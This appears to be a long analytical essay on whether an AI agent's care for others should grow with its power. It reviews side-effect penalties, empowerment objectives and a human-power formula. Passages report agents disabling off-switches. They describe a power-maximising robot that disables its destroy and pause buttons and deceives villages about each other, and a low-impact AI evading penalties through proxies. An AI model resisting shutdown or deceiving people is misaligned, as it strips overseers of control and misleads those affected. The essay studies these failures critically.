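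Suppose that crossing at once saves a pedestrian time worth 5 pence, and that a collision would cost her the equivalent of £50,000. She gains by stepping out if the chance of a collision is below one in a million. With a human driver, the chance might be one in 100,000, an expected loss of 50 pence, so she waits. If a self-driving car stops more reliably, the chance might fall to one in 10 million, an expected loss of half a penny, so she crosses. If enough people did the same, the car would move very slowly through a busy town centre.

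Geisslinger and colleagues suggest that the responsibility principle could discourage this, because the planner would give less weight to people who step out illegally. But it could deter only people who knew about the rule and believed it. It would also reduce protection for a young child who ran out without thinking. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that software may not be able to tell a careless pedestrian from someone running for their life, and they never let the weight fall to zero. Even so, making a car less careful with people who make mistakes fits badly with the reasons for protecting vulnerable people.

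A better reply is that exploiting cautious cars mostly causes delay, which is a much smaller harm than being run over, and a city can reduce the delay with well-placed crossings and signals. People also still have a reason not to step out a few metres ahead of a car, because no car can stop instantly. Millard-Ball himself suggested that cars that had to give way might make city centres better places to walk. Whether that counts as exploitation depends partly on who had the better claim to the street. The objection is stronger where slow traffic delays buses and ambulances, whose passengers have done nothing to endanger anyone.

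### When caution causes harm

A planner that accepted no risk would never let the car move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, in which a robot in a crowd stands still because every path carries some chance of a collision. A stationary car can also be dangerous. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat the dark junctions as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff for confirmation first. A surge in these requests caused delays, and some cars blocked the streets.

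A routine meant to make the car safe can also injure someone directly. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from the company Cruise, which hit her as well. The car stopped, then tried to pull over, as its software was designed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. Pulling over is normally the cautious choice, but it was disastrous here because the car had lost track of the person it had hit.

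Giving way too often can bring a car closer to the people it is trying to protect. Tolksdorf and colleagues compared the selfish planner with the altruistic one in simulated junction scenarios. When other drivers were very uncertain about the car's movements, the altruistic car travelled 11% less distance than the selfish one and was on average 12% closer to the nearest road user. Part of this may be an artefact of the simulation, in which traffic never reacted to a waiting car.

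These cases are a reason to count the risks of stopping, rather than to give pedestrians less weight. A planner should consider the risk to a driver behind who may have to brake hard and to a patient in a delayed ambulance. It can also adjust its caution to the situation. In a merging scenario, Tolksdorf and colleagues' collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict what the car would do, and waited for a larger gap when they could not. Similarly, a car near a school can slow down where a child might be hidden and drive normally once it can see the pavement clearly.

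## Can an agent be trained to leave the world around it mostly unchanged?

A self-driving car's planner protects cyclists because its designers programmed it to account for them. But a robot in a kitchen or warehouse can do damage that its designers didn't think to rule out, so since about 2015 researchers have tried to build agents that change as little as possible beyond their task. This approach should appeal to anyone who thinks care should grow with power. Holding all agents to the same small effect restrains powerful ones more, since they could otherwise change far more. It also doesn't require anyone to measure an agent's power or work out who is vulnerable.

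### Side effects and penalties

Many agents learn by reinforcement learning. They try actions, receive a numerical reward for some of the results, and gradually favour the actions that earn the most. Suppose a robot earns 50 points for carrying a box across a room and loses one point per step. A vase stands on the shortest path, and walking around it takes two extra steps. The designer's reward leaves out the vase, so the robot scores two points more by smashing it.

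The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, then one for scratched floors and another for frightened cats, but the list would never be complete. An impact measure is a general substitute for the list: a term in the agent's objective that penalises changes to the world beyond its task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

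task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

The measure compares the result of an action with a baseline state of the world, and β sets how heavily a deviation from that baseline counts. If the robot loses five points for smashing the vase, it will walk around the vase. A penalty also leaves room for changes that the task requires. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a robot that could never do anything irreversible could never make one. If the robot instead earns 50 points for the omelette and loses five for the broken eggs, it will go ahead.

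### A world without the agent

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had much more powerful systems in mind. An AI whose only goal was to filter spam could achieve it by shutting down the internet. They proposed giving such an AI the objective

U = u − μR

where u rewards the task, R is a penalty for impact and μ is the weight of the penalty. Their baseline is a world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on.

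Every action moves some atoms, so R has to exclude trivial differences. Armstrong and Levinstein would describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI would estimate the probability of each combination of values with the AI on and with it off, and R would be the largest gap between the two probabilities. If the largest change was from 30% to 31%, R would be 0.01, and if it was from 30% to 90%, R would be 0.6. An AI that took over the world would disturb so many measurements that it would have trouble keeping R low.

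Training an agent to keep certain measurements of the world mostly unchanged might prevent a catastrophe, but it does little to protect individuals. A purchasing agent could ruin one potter without noticeably changing the air in Dhaka or prices in Shanghai. Adding her income to the measurements would help her, but then someone would again have to identify everyone worth protecting.

### Keeping options open

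Krakovna and colleagues measure impact by what the agent can no longer bring about. In the simplest version, the reachability of a state is 1 if the agent can be sure of getting there eventually and 0 if it never can. Their penalty, relative reachability, is the average loss of reachability across all possible states:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

Here N is the number of states, and R(x, s) is the reachability of state s from x. Suppose the states differ only in which of three vases are intact, so there are eight states. While all three vases are intact, the agent can reach all eight states, because it can break any combination of vases. After it breaks one, it can reach only four, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. Breaking two brings the penalty to 0.75, and breaking all three brings it to 0.875.

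A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty for breaking the first vase and nothing more for breaking the others. Relative reachability is better, but each broken vase still adds only half as much to the penalty as the one before. If the vases belonged to three people, the last owner would get a quarter of the protection the first got.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of side goals that it does not pursue, and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them. For each side goal i, Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for that goal from then on. The normalised penalty for an action is

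Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(doing nothing)

and the agent's reward falls by this amount multiplied by a weight, λ. Suppose that three side goals are worth 10, 8 and 6 to the agent if it does nothing, and that an action would cut the second to 2. The penalty is (0 + 6 + 0) ÷ (10 + 8 + 6) = 6/24, or 0.25. With λ at 0.67, the researchers' usual setting, the action costs about 0.17 points of reward.

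An action that raised the third goal from 6 to 12 would receive the same penalty. Turner and colleagues penalise gains because an agent that expected its operators to shut it down could greatly improve its prospects by hiding. Attainable utility preservation therefore limits an agent's power, whereas the scaling claim is that an agent owes more care as its power grows. Pettit would still want an outside check, since the developer who chose λ could lower it.

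### A bystander's path

Suppose the agent is a warehouse robot whose three side goals are reaching the loading bay, recharging and scanning shelves. It leaves a pallet across a passage that only a colleague in a wheelchair uses, so she cannot get to her desk. But the robot's side goals are still worth 10, 8 and 6, so the penalty is 0/24, or zero.

This result depends on the choice of side goals. If a fourth goal had rewarded the robot for every minute she spent at her desk, blocking the passage would have reduced that goal's value. But the reduction would be slight, because the measure depends on how easily the robot could repair the situation, and it could move the pallet away in seconds. Her vulnerability depends on how easily she could repair it herself, and she may be unable to move the pallet at all.

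In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) call such measures "indexical" because they are defined by the agent's own abilities. They point out that a sufficiently powerful agent could do something drastic and still be able to achieve all its goals. This is the opposite of what the scaling claim requires, because a stronger robot can clear the passage faster and so gets a smaller penalty for blocking it.

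Measures of change in the world itself have a different problem, which is that the size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that realises its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be a much smaller change. Similarly, a robot that clears a fallen tree from a path moves far more mass than one that takes a white cane from its owner, though taking the cane does more harm.

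### Compared with what?

The most obvious baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld, a simple simulation on a small grid. A dish of sushi moved along a conveyor belt toward a hungry person while the agent walked to a goal. With this baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt, because nobody could restore it once the person had eaten it. A powerful agent with the same baseline might stop people from making permanent changes to their own lives.

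Another approach compares the world with how it would have developed if the agent had never acted. The agent then leaves the sushi alone, since the person would have eaten it anyway. In another test, the agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a belt that would have carried it over the edge. With this baseline, most agents rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. It would have broken without them, so undoing the rescue reduced their penalty.

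Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves the vase safe. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, relative reachability and attainable utility both came close to the best possible score with this baseline. They also did so in a puzzle where the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner.

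Turner and colleagues compared several designs in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, returning a rescued vase to the belt, and stopping a pallet that was on its way to someone. The table shows which designs achieved the best outcome:

| Design | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
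| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, never-acted baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agents avoided the person even though nobody had specified that people matter. Their side goals, usually 30 of them, gave a random value to every possible state of the grid. Bumping into the person removed that person from the simulation, which put many of those states out of reach. The person therefore affected the agents' choices only as the crate did, by changing which states they could reach.

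### SafeLife

These grids had at most a few dozen states and one side effect each. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent can upset a pattern just by walking past it, and the disturbance can spread. Wainwright and Eckersley thought that impact measures needed more research before they would work in large, changing environments.

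Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained agents to build patterns of grey cells or remove red ones. The reward ignored green cells. The researchers measured side effects by how far the green patterns ended up from where they would have been without the agent. They used attainable utility preservation with only one side goal, which software generated by compressing what the agent saw into a single number. The table compares these agents with ones that the researchers trained in the same way without a penalty:

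| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% as many | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% as many | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% as many | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% as many | Similar |

Surprisingly, a penalty could raise the reward, and Turner and colleagues suggest this may be because it helped the agents learn faster. A simpler penalty for any difference from the starting state reduced side effects more when little else was changing, but in the task where new cells kept appearing, an agent trained with it wandered about and usually earned nothing.

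The results show that an agent can avoid much damage that nobody has described to it. They are weaker evidence about how agents behave in unfamiliar places, because Turner and colleagues mostly tested the agents on the same boards used in training. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training boards, though the penalty still helped.

### Delayed, wanted and harmful effects

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains why even the stepwise baseline can fail. If an agent is driving a car, doing nothing causes a crash. An agent that compared its actions with doing nothing would receive no penalty for injuries that the crash would have caused anyway.

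The stepwise baseline also removes the reason to clean up. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty. Lindner and colleagues want an agent to undo what it did as a means to its task, such as opening a door, but not the purpose of the task, such as rescuing a vase. They suggest using a map of causes and effects to tell the two apart, which is easier for a task with a clear end than for one that continues indefinitely.

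Delayed harm is difficult for a similar reason. In Turner and colleagues' off-switch test, the agent had two steps in which to disable the switch. Staying on was worth 250 points if it disabled the switch at the first step and 249 if it waited, because it could still disable the switch at the second. The penalty for disabling it immediately was therefore only 1, whereas comparing that action with an actual shutdown would have made the penalty 250. The successful version simulated several steps ahead but assumed that the agent would do nothing after its next action. Lindner and colleagues object that such an agent could consider jumping but could not plan the landing.

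Their most important objection is that somebody still has to say which effects are bad. Suppose a chemical plant can make the same product by two processes, one releasing 100 kg of oxygen and the other 10 kg of a toxic gas. An agent that minimises the mass of waste will choose the toxic gas. Increasing the penalty does not help the people living downwind unless the penalty is large enough to shut down the plant. The same measure could also discourage the agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so for free.

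The penalty's weight is also hard to set. Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a weight so high that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI becomes useful. They warn that one small reduction could take the AI straight from useless to dangerous. Even in SafeLife, agents stopped moving when the weight was high enough.

An agent might also avoid the penalty by building a second agent with greater abilities, or by persuading a person to do the work, as Naiff and Goel describe. A limit on gains in the first agent's own abilities would not cover this. Armstrong and Levinstein recognised that many agents could do great damage together even if each had little impact.

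### Language models as judges of impact

Recent work has applied these ideas to language-model agents, partly by letting other models judge which actions are bad. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the attainable-utility penalty by replacing the agent's side goals with scores from several weaker models, which they call overseers. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

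U(action) − λ × Σ |qᵢ(action) − qᵢ(baseline)|

where U is the agent's own rating of the action and qᵢ is the score from overseer i. Suppose the agent rates an action 8 and the baseline 5, and the overseers' scores for the two differ by 6 in total. If λ is 0.4, the action is worth 5.6 and the agent takes it. If λ is 0.6, it is worth 4.4 and the agent takes the baseline action instead.

Overman and Bayati choose an acceptable rate of violations and adjust λ as the agent works, so they don't have to guess its value. With a target of 15%, λ rose by 0.085 after a step with one avoidable violation and fell by 0.015 after a clean one. The changes cancel out when 15% of steps contain a violation.

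They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games that reward players for reaching goals, sometimes by lying, stealing or hurting people. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. Since the games have no option to do nothing, the baseline was the action with the fewest violations. These are the averages for ten runs of one game:

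| Target | Avoidable violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always take the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

The agent could avoid about two fifths of its violations without losing reward, but avoiding more reduced its reward. The overseers' instructions specify what counts as bad, which partly answers Lindner and colleagues' objection. However, a target for the average guarantees little protection for a weaker party, because an agent could stay within 15% while directing every violation at the same defenceless character.

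The method can also discourage kindness. If an overseer rates the baseline action 6 for preventing harm, the method penalizes an action rated 9 as much as one rated 3. The method is therefore a poor fit for the assistance version of the scaling claim.

### Counting other people's futures

The warehouse robot ignored its colleague because its penalty covered only its own abilities. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, trained agents to count what other people will be able to do afterwards. When the agent finishes its task, it receives an extra reward based on how well the others can expect to do from then on. Leaving out a discount for time, its objective is

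α₁ × the agent's own reward + α₂ × the others' expected future reward

The numbers α₁ and α₂, which the researchers call caring coefficients, set how much each side counts. Earlier papers had similar ideas. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), an agent estimates another's reward by treating the other's position as its own, which works only if the two share some goals. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines bad side effects by what they prevent other agents from doing, but its method is for software that plans from explicit rules instead of learning from rewards.

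Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested their method in a simulated kitchen that two cooks use in turn. They compared it with an agent that considered only its own task and one that also considered its own ability to do the next cook's task. Each entry gives the extra steps for the agent, then for the next cook:

| What the agent counts | Salad | Peanuts | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own task | 0, cannot cook | 0, cannot cook | 0, cannot cook | 0, 0 |
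| Its own future abilities | 1, 0 | 1, cannot cook | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| The next cook's future | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad test, an agent that counted only its own future still closed the fridge, because it would need fresh ingredients just as the next cook would. In the peanut test, the next cook had an allergy that the agent did not share. An agent that counted only its own future wiped the kitchen in one step, which left it unusable for her. The agent that counted her future spent two steps disinfecting it. In the salt test, a tall agent that counted only its own future put the salt on a high shelf, where a shorter cook needed an extra step to get it. Only the method that counted the next cook's future fully protected her in all the tests, and the agent never spent more than two steps on it. In the cookie test, the agent went beyond avoiding harm and preheated the oven.

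Even a little concern for others can be enough to make an agent put things back. In an earlier version of the work, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) had two agents share a workshop with one key. A selfish agent left with the key, scoring −24 while the other scored −123. Returning the key lowered its own score by one point, to −25, and raised the other's by 90, to −33, so returning it was worthwhile once the other's reward counted for more than a ninetieth of its own. If the other's reward counted for more than its own, the agent let the other go first, which swapped their scores and left the total at −58.

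Greater concern for one person can burden someone else. In one test, the owner of a garden lost 20 points whenever anyone walked across it. An agent that gave her losses the same weight as its own walked around the garden. When her losses counted ten times as much, the agent treated each crossing as a loss of 200 points, so it gave up 50 points to put up a fence. A third party then had to take the long way round too.

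The method also doesn't necessarily help the person with the fewest options first. In another test, the agent had to leave a mailroom key where five others might need it. Two could enter the nearest room, four could enter a second room, and all five could enter a distant common area. The agent left the key in the nearest room with α₂ at 1 and in the second room with α₂ at 5. It walked to the common area, the only place the person with the least access could reach, only when α₂ was 25. She was one of five equally likely users, so serving her added only a fifth to the expected benefit.

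The 2021 version includes a formula that would favour her by counting only the expected reward of whichever agent would be worst off. She gets nothing unless the key is in the common area, so the agent would take it there at a lower α₂. This is an extreme form of the priority version, because the agent would impose large losses on the other four for a tiny gain to her, as long as she remained the worst off. Other researchers who have proposed measures of human power that favour the weakest also have to decide how strongly to favour them.

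Rewards may not be comparable between people either, and an agent that measured them in money would undercount the potter's losses. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that, because the extra reward comes at the end, an agent expecting a low one may prefer never to finish. In nearly all their experiments, they told the agent exactly what the others wanted. If that information is wrong, an agent that tries to be considerate can do harm.

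## Can an objective give most weight to those with least power?

An agent that tries to help bystanders get what they want first has to know what they want. Some researchers avoid this problem by measuring a person's power, meaning how much she is able to do, whatever her goals are. An agent could try to protect everyone's power and treat a loss as more serious when it falls on someone who has little. Its objective would contain the priority version of the scaling claim, with power in place of well-being.

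### How much a person can change

The best-known measure of this kind is *empowerment*. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, define it as the most information, in bits, that someone's actions can transmit to her own later perceptions. Suppose a woman must leave a hall by one of four doors, each leading to a different room. Her choice has four results that she can tell apart, so she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Locking two doors leaves her with 1 bit. If only one door opens, she has none, because she can reach only one room. She would also have none if every door led to a random room, because her choice would no longer affect where she went.

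Klyubin and colleagues had in mind animals and robots that increase their own empowerment. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposed robots that also increase a human's empowerment. In one of its simulations, a laser stops a person from crossing a room but cannot harm the robot. When she comes near the beam, the robot can increase her empowerment most by blocking it. The robot also has a reason not to stand right beside her, where it would be in her way. Neither behavior needs its own rule.

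The robot still needs to recognise the person, know what she can do and predict the results. It also looks only a short way ahead. Salge and Polani point out that such a robot might save someone from falling into a pit, but would have trouble recognising the value of an environmental law, which restricts people now to prevent damage later.

Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes an assistant trained to increase its user's empowerment. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. That is encouraging for users, but an assistant often affects other people too.

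### Helping one person at another's expense

Salge and Polani noticed that control over a shared thing is limited, so if one party has all of it, the other has none. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, showed how this can hurt bystanders. An assistant that increases one person's empowerment can significantly reduce another's, even though it has no goal of doing so. A fuller version of the work, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), defines the harm as

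bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − her empowerment with the trained assistant

The reference assistant acts at random. If the result is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

Yang and colleagues also prove when this must happen. Some of the assistant's actions help the user but reduce the bystander's empowerment. Suppose the trained assistant takes ten more of these actions than the random one, and each reduces her empowerment by at least 0.2 units. She loses at least 2 units, so she must end up worse off if the assistant's other actions give her back less than that.

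To find out how often it does happen, they generated 400 random layouts of walls and boxes on a five-by-five grid. A user and a bystander walked to goals that moved whenever they reached them, and the assistant could shift boxes. One kind of assistant maximised the user's empowerment, while another guessed the user's goal and helped with that. Each row of the table covers 100 layouts and gives the share in which the assistant disempowered the bystander:

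| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Guesses user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More power did not always make the assistant more harmful. The two objectives gave similar results for the weaker assistants, and the differences were statistically significant only when the assistant could move any box. The ability to freeze the bystander for three steps raised the rate from 58% to 96% under one objective and made little difference under the other. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-guessing assistant treated her movements as noise and froze her to remove it. The other assistant's calculations already treated her movements as random, so it had less reason to stop her.

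In other layouts, the assistant stood on the bystander's goal, or built a narrow passage and stood in it. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left her there because the user never needed to go to that corner. This last case counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which will sometimes free her by accident. If the baseline were an assistant that did nothing, leaving her trapped would not count as a loss. Anyone who thinks the assistant wronged her is relying on the assistance version of the scaling claim.

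The rates also measure only how often bystanders lost power, not how much, and the simulated bystanders never learned to work around the assistant. Still, the experiment is good evidence that an assistant working to empower one person does not thereby protect other people's power.

Yang and colleagues tried an obvious remedy, adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight. In 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased her empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. Equal weighting also treats an extra bit of empowerment the same whether the person has one bit or ten, and Yang and colleagues know of no correct answer about whom to favour.

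### From possible goals to bits of power

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham propose an answer in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and give a fuller derivation in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). Their robot considers every goal a person might have and calculates how well she could achieve each one, without ever trying to learn what she actually wants.

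Each goal a person might have first gets a score, C, between 0 and 1. This is the probability that she would reach the goal if she had it, reduced for delay. If each step of waiting reduces the score by a tenth, a goal she is certain to reach in two steps scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If she has only an even chance of reaching it in two steps, it scores 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405. The probability depends on her mistakes, other people's behaviour and the robot's plans.

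The second step combines the scores into her individual power:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

Here ζ must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Suppose the only goals are sales to particular buyers, and delay is ignored. A potter who can be sure of selling to either of two buyers has log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit. With four possible buyers but only an even chance of selling to whichever she chose, she would have log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. Squaring the scores makes two reliable options worth more than four doubtful ones. A wholesaler who can be sure of selling to any of 32 buyers has 5 bits.

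### Adding people together

The third step combines different people's power into one total, P. Heitzig and Potham start from conditions that they think any reasonable total should meet, then prove which formulas meet them all. Some of the conditions are uncontroversial: the total should depend only on how much power each person has, rise if anyone's power rises, and stay the same if people swap amounts.

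Another condition is that the ranking of two situations shouldn't change if everybody's goals become equally harder to reach. Such a change subtracts the same number of bits from each person's power. Together with the earlier conditions, this leaves three possibilities: the value of an extra bit can grow as a person becomes more powerful, stay constant, or shrink by a fixed proportion with each bit.

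Either of two further conditions leaves only the last possibility. *Inequality aversion* requires the total to rise when a bit moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, provided that this does not reverse their positions. A bit must therefore be worth more to the weaker person. *Limited trade-off* requires that some losses to one person be too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to outweigh. That is possible only if there is a ceiling on how much one person's power can add to the total, however many bits she gets. The result is

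P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where a larger ξ gives more weight to the least powerful. The proof shows that anyone who accepts the conditions has to accept a formula of this kind. It can't show that they should accept the conditions, and a person who sees nothing wrong with inequality of power will reject both of the last two.

The conditions also don't determine ξ, except that it must be greater than zero. Heitzig and Potham chose 1 in the 2025 paper and left it open in 2026. With ξ at 1, the total for the potter and the wholesaler is

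P = −log₂ (2⁻¹ + 2⁻⁵) = −log₂ 0.53125 ≈ 0.91

If the potter loses her only bit, P falls to about −0.04, a drop of 0.96. If the wholesaler loses one of his five, P falls to about 0.83, a drop of 0.08. Her loss therefore counts nearly twelve times as much as his. Other values of ξ give very different results:

| ξ | Drop in P if the potter loses a bit | Drop in P if the wholesaler loses a bit | Ratio |
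|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 11.6 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.02 | 119 |

When each loses a bit, the wholesaler loses more buyers than she does, since he goes from 32 to 16 while she goes from two to one. But with ξ at 1, a bit counts about twice as much for somebody who has half as many options, and a single option counts about four times as much.

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose the value 1 because it protects a person's last choice. If the robot takes someone from one bit to zero, leaving her no choice, it can't make up for the loss by giving more power to one other person who already has at least one bit. But this protection can fail when more than one person gains. Suppose three people have one bit each, and the robot can take the first person's bit to raise the other two to three bits each. The sum inside the logarithm falls from 1.5 to 1.25, so P rises and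 the robot has a reason to take the bit.

Under the 2026 paper's general rule, if everyone starts at one bit, no gain to k others can outweigh the loss of one person's last bit as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Setting ξ at 2 protects her against three people, and protecting her against a million would take a ξ of about 20. At that level, the robot's decisions would depend almost entirely on the weakest person's position. A separate rule would be a better way to guarantee everyone a minimum of choice.

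This objective favours people who have little power, whereas Parfit's priority favours people who are badly off. A contented millionaire locked in a cell would get extra weight here because he can do so little. The robot's own power does not appear in the formula. A stronger robot has more ways to raise or lower P, so it has more to consider, but the potter's loss has the same weight whether a weak robot or a strong one causes it.

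### What such a robot would do

The complete objective also combines P over time and across uncertain futures, again giving extra weight to the worst periods and outcomes. The robot then favours actions that lead to more long-term human power, but does not always choose the best one. Heitzig (2025) explains in *GSAI Seminar October 2025* that this is because a robot that fully maximised the total would be guaranteed not to disempower humanity only if its model of the world was right and the formula captured everything important about power.

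Heitzig and Potham prove several results about how the robot would behave in very simple situations. It would limit how many options it offers people, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. In their model of human error, a fairly careless person would get about six options and a more careful one about nineteen. A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would instead offer as many as it could.

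The robot would also sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces her score for getting what she wants by 1%. If the robot obeys at once, her score is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm, and starts again when her answers don't match, her score rises to 0.96. A second confirmation would lower it slightly because of the extra delay, so the robot asks once.

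An agent with this objective would make binding promises about its future behaviour if it could, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. Such promises might partly satisfy Pettit, who wants power to be under a check that its holder can't remove at will.

He would be more troubled by another of Heitzig and Potham's results, which concerns a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. The robot usually disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently deprive people of its help. It usually leaves the pause button working, but not if its help is too useful. Its reason to take away a person's control over it grows stronger as she depends on it more. In one numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot disables the pause button if it expects her to press it more than about one time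 in eleven.

The measure has the same flaw. It estimates her power from what she can achieve given how the robot plans to behave, so she counts as powerful while the robot helps her, even if it could stop at any time. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the robot assume a small chance that it will break down or turn against people. It would then have a reason not to make them too dependent on it, but it would still decide how much dependence was too much.

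They offer other predictions without proof. They expect the robot to follow social norms, to hesitate before giving people the means to hurt themselves, and usually to divide money equally between two people. It might also gain more power than the people it helps, for example by doing research that only it can understand. It might deceive people about each other when the truth would leave them worse off. For example, if each of two villages would stop overfishing a lake only if it expected the other to stop, the robot might tell each village that the other already had.

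The only simulation in either paper had one robot and one human. A locked door separated the human from most of a small grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but not whether the weights protect the weaker of two people. The proofs about behaviour also involve only one person. Yang and colleagues came closest to a test in an experiment with two people, but they gave both the same weight.

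### Which goals count

The robot calculates everyone's power from its model of the world, so a mistake in that model could make a harmful plan look harmless. Heitzig and Potham call this "wishful thinking" and want independent researchers to try to make the system fail.

Even with a perfect model, the result depends on how the designers list the possible goals. Suppose they count selling bowls in each of 16 glazes as a separate goal. The potter can still sell to only two buyers, but she can now reach 32 goals, which gives her 5 bits of power. If the designers don't divide the wholesaler's goals in the same way, she seems to be as powerful as he is and loses her extra protection. Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, but then the result depends on how finely the model divides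 the world into states.

The formula also leaves out which goals people have. Suppose the potter needs £500 by the end of the month. A robot could increase her power by giving her access to eight workshops she will never use, and this might count for more than the one sale she needs. Under the formula, pain matters only if it stops her from doing something. A burn that hurt for a week but left her able to work would reduce her power very little, though most people would go to some trouble to avoid it.

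Heitzig and Potham deliberately leave people's actual goals out of the objective. They argue that goals change and that nobody can reliably infer them from behaviour, so a robot that acted on its guesses could be confidently wrong. This is a good reason to keep options open for people whose wishes are unknown, but a weaker reason to ignore a person who has just said what she needs. Heitzig and Potham accept that, as a compromise, the robot could start by treating all goals alike and give more weight to some as it learns about the person.

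### Who counts

The formula takes the list of people as given, and P can depend heavily on who is on it. Suppose the potter dies, with ξ at 1. If the robot still counts her, at zero bits, P falls from 0.91 to −0.04. If it takes her off the list, leaving only the wholesaler, P rises to 5. A designer therefore has to make sure that the robot can never raise P by shortening the list.

Adding someone with limited power to the list lowers the total. If a third person arrives with 5 bits, as many as the wholesaler has, P falls from 0.91 to 0.83, although nobody has lost anything. This follows from another of Heitzig and Potham's conditions, that adding a person with unlimited power leaves the total unchanged. A robot that could influence how many children people had would therefore have a reason to discourage births. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of this kind in large populations, and also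 disputes about who counts as human. Their formula covers only humans, so it doesn't count a guide dog's power.

### Taking from the strong

The robot may also have a reason to take power from people who have done nothing wrong, because P does not depend on whether they gained it fairly or by fraud. Suppose the only way to get the potter two more buyers would take away 28 of the wholesaler's 32. She would go from one bit to two, and he would go from five to two. With ξ at 1, P would rise from 0.91 to 1, so the robot would favour the action, although it destroys fourteen options for each one it creates.

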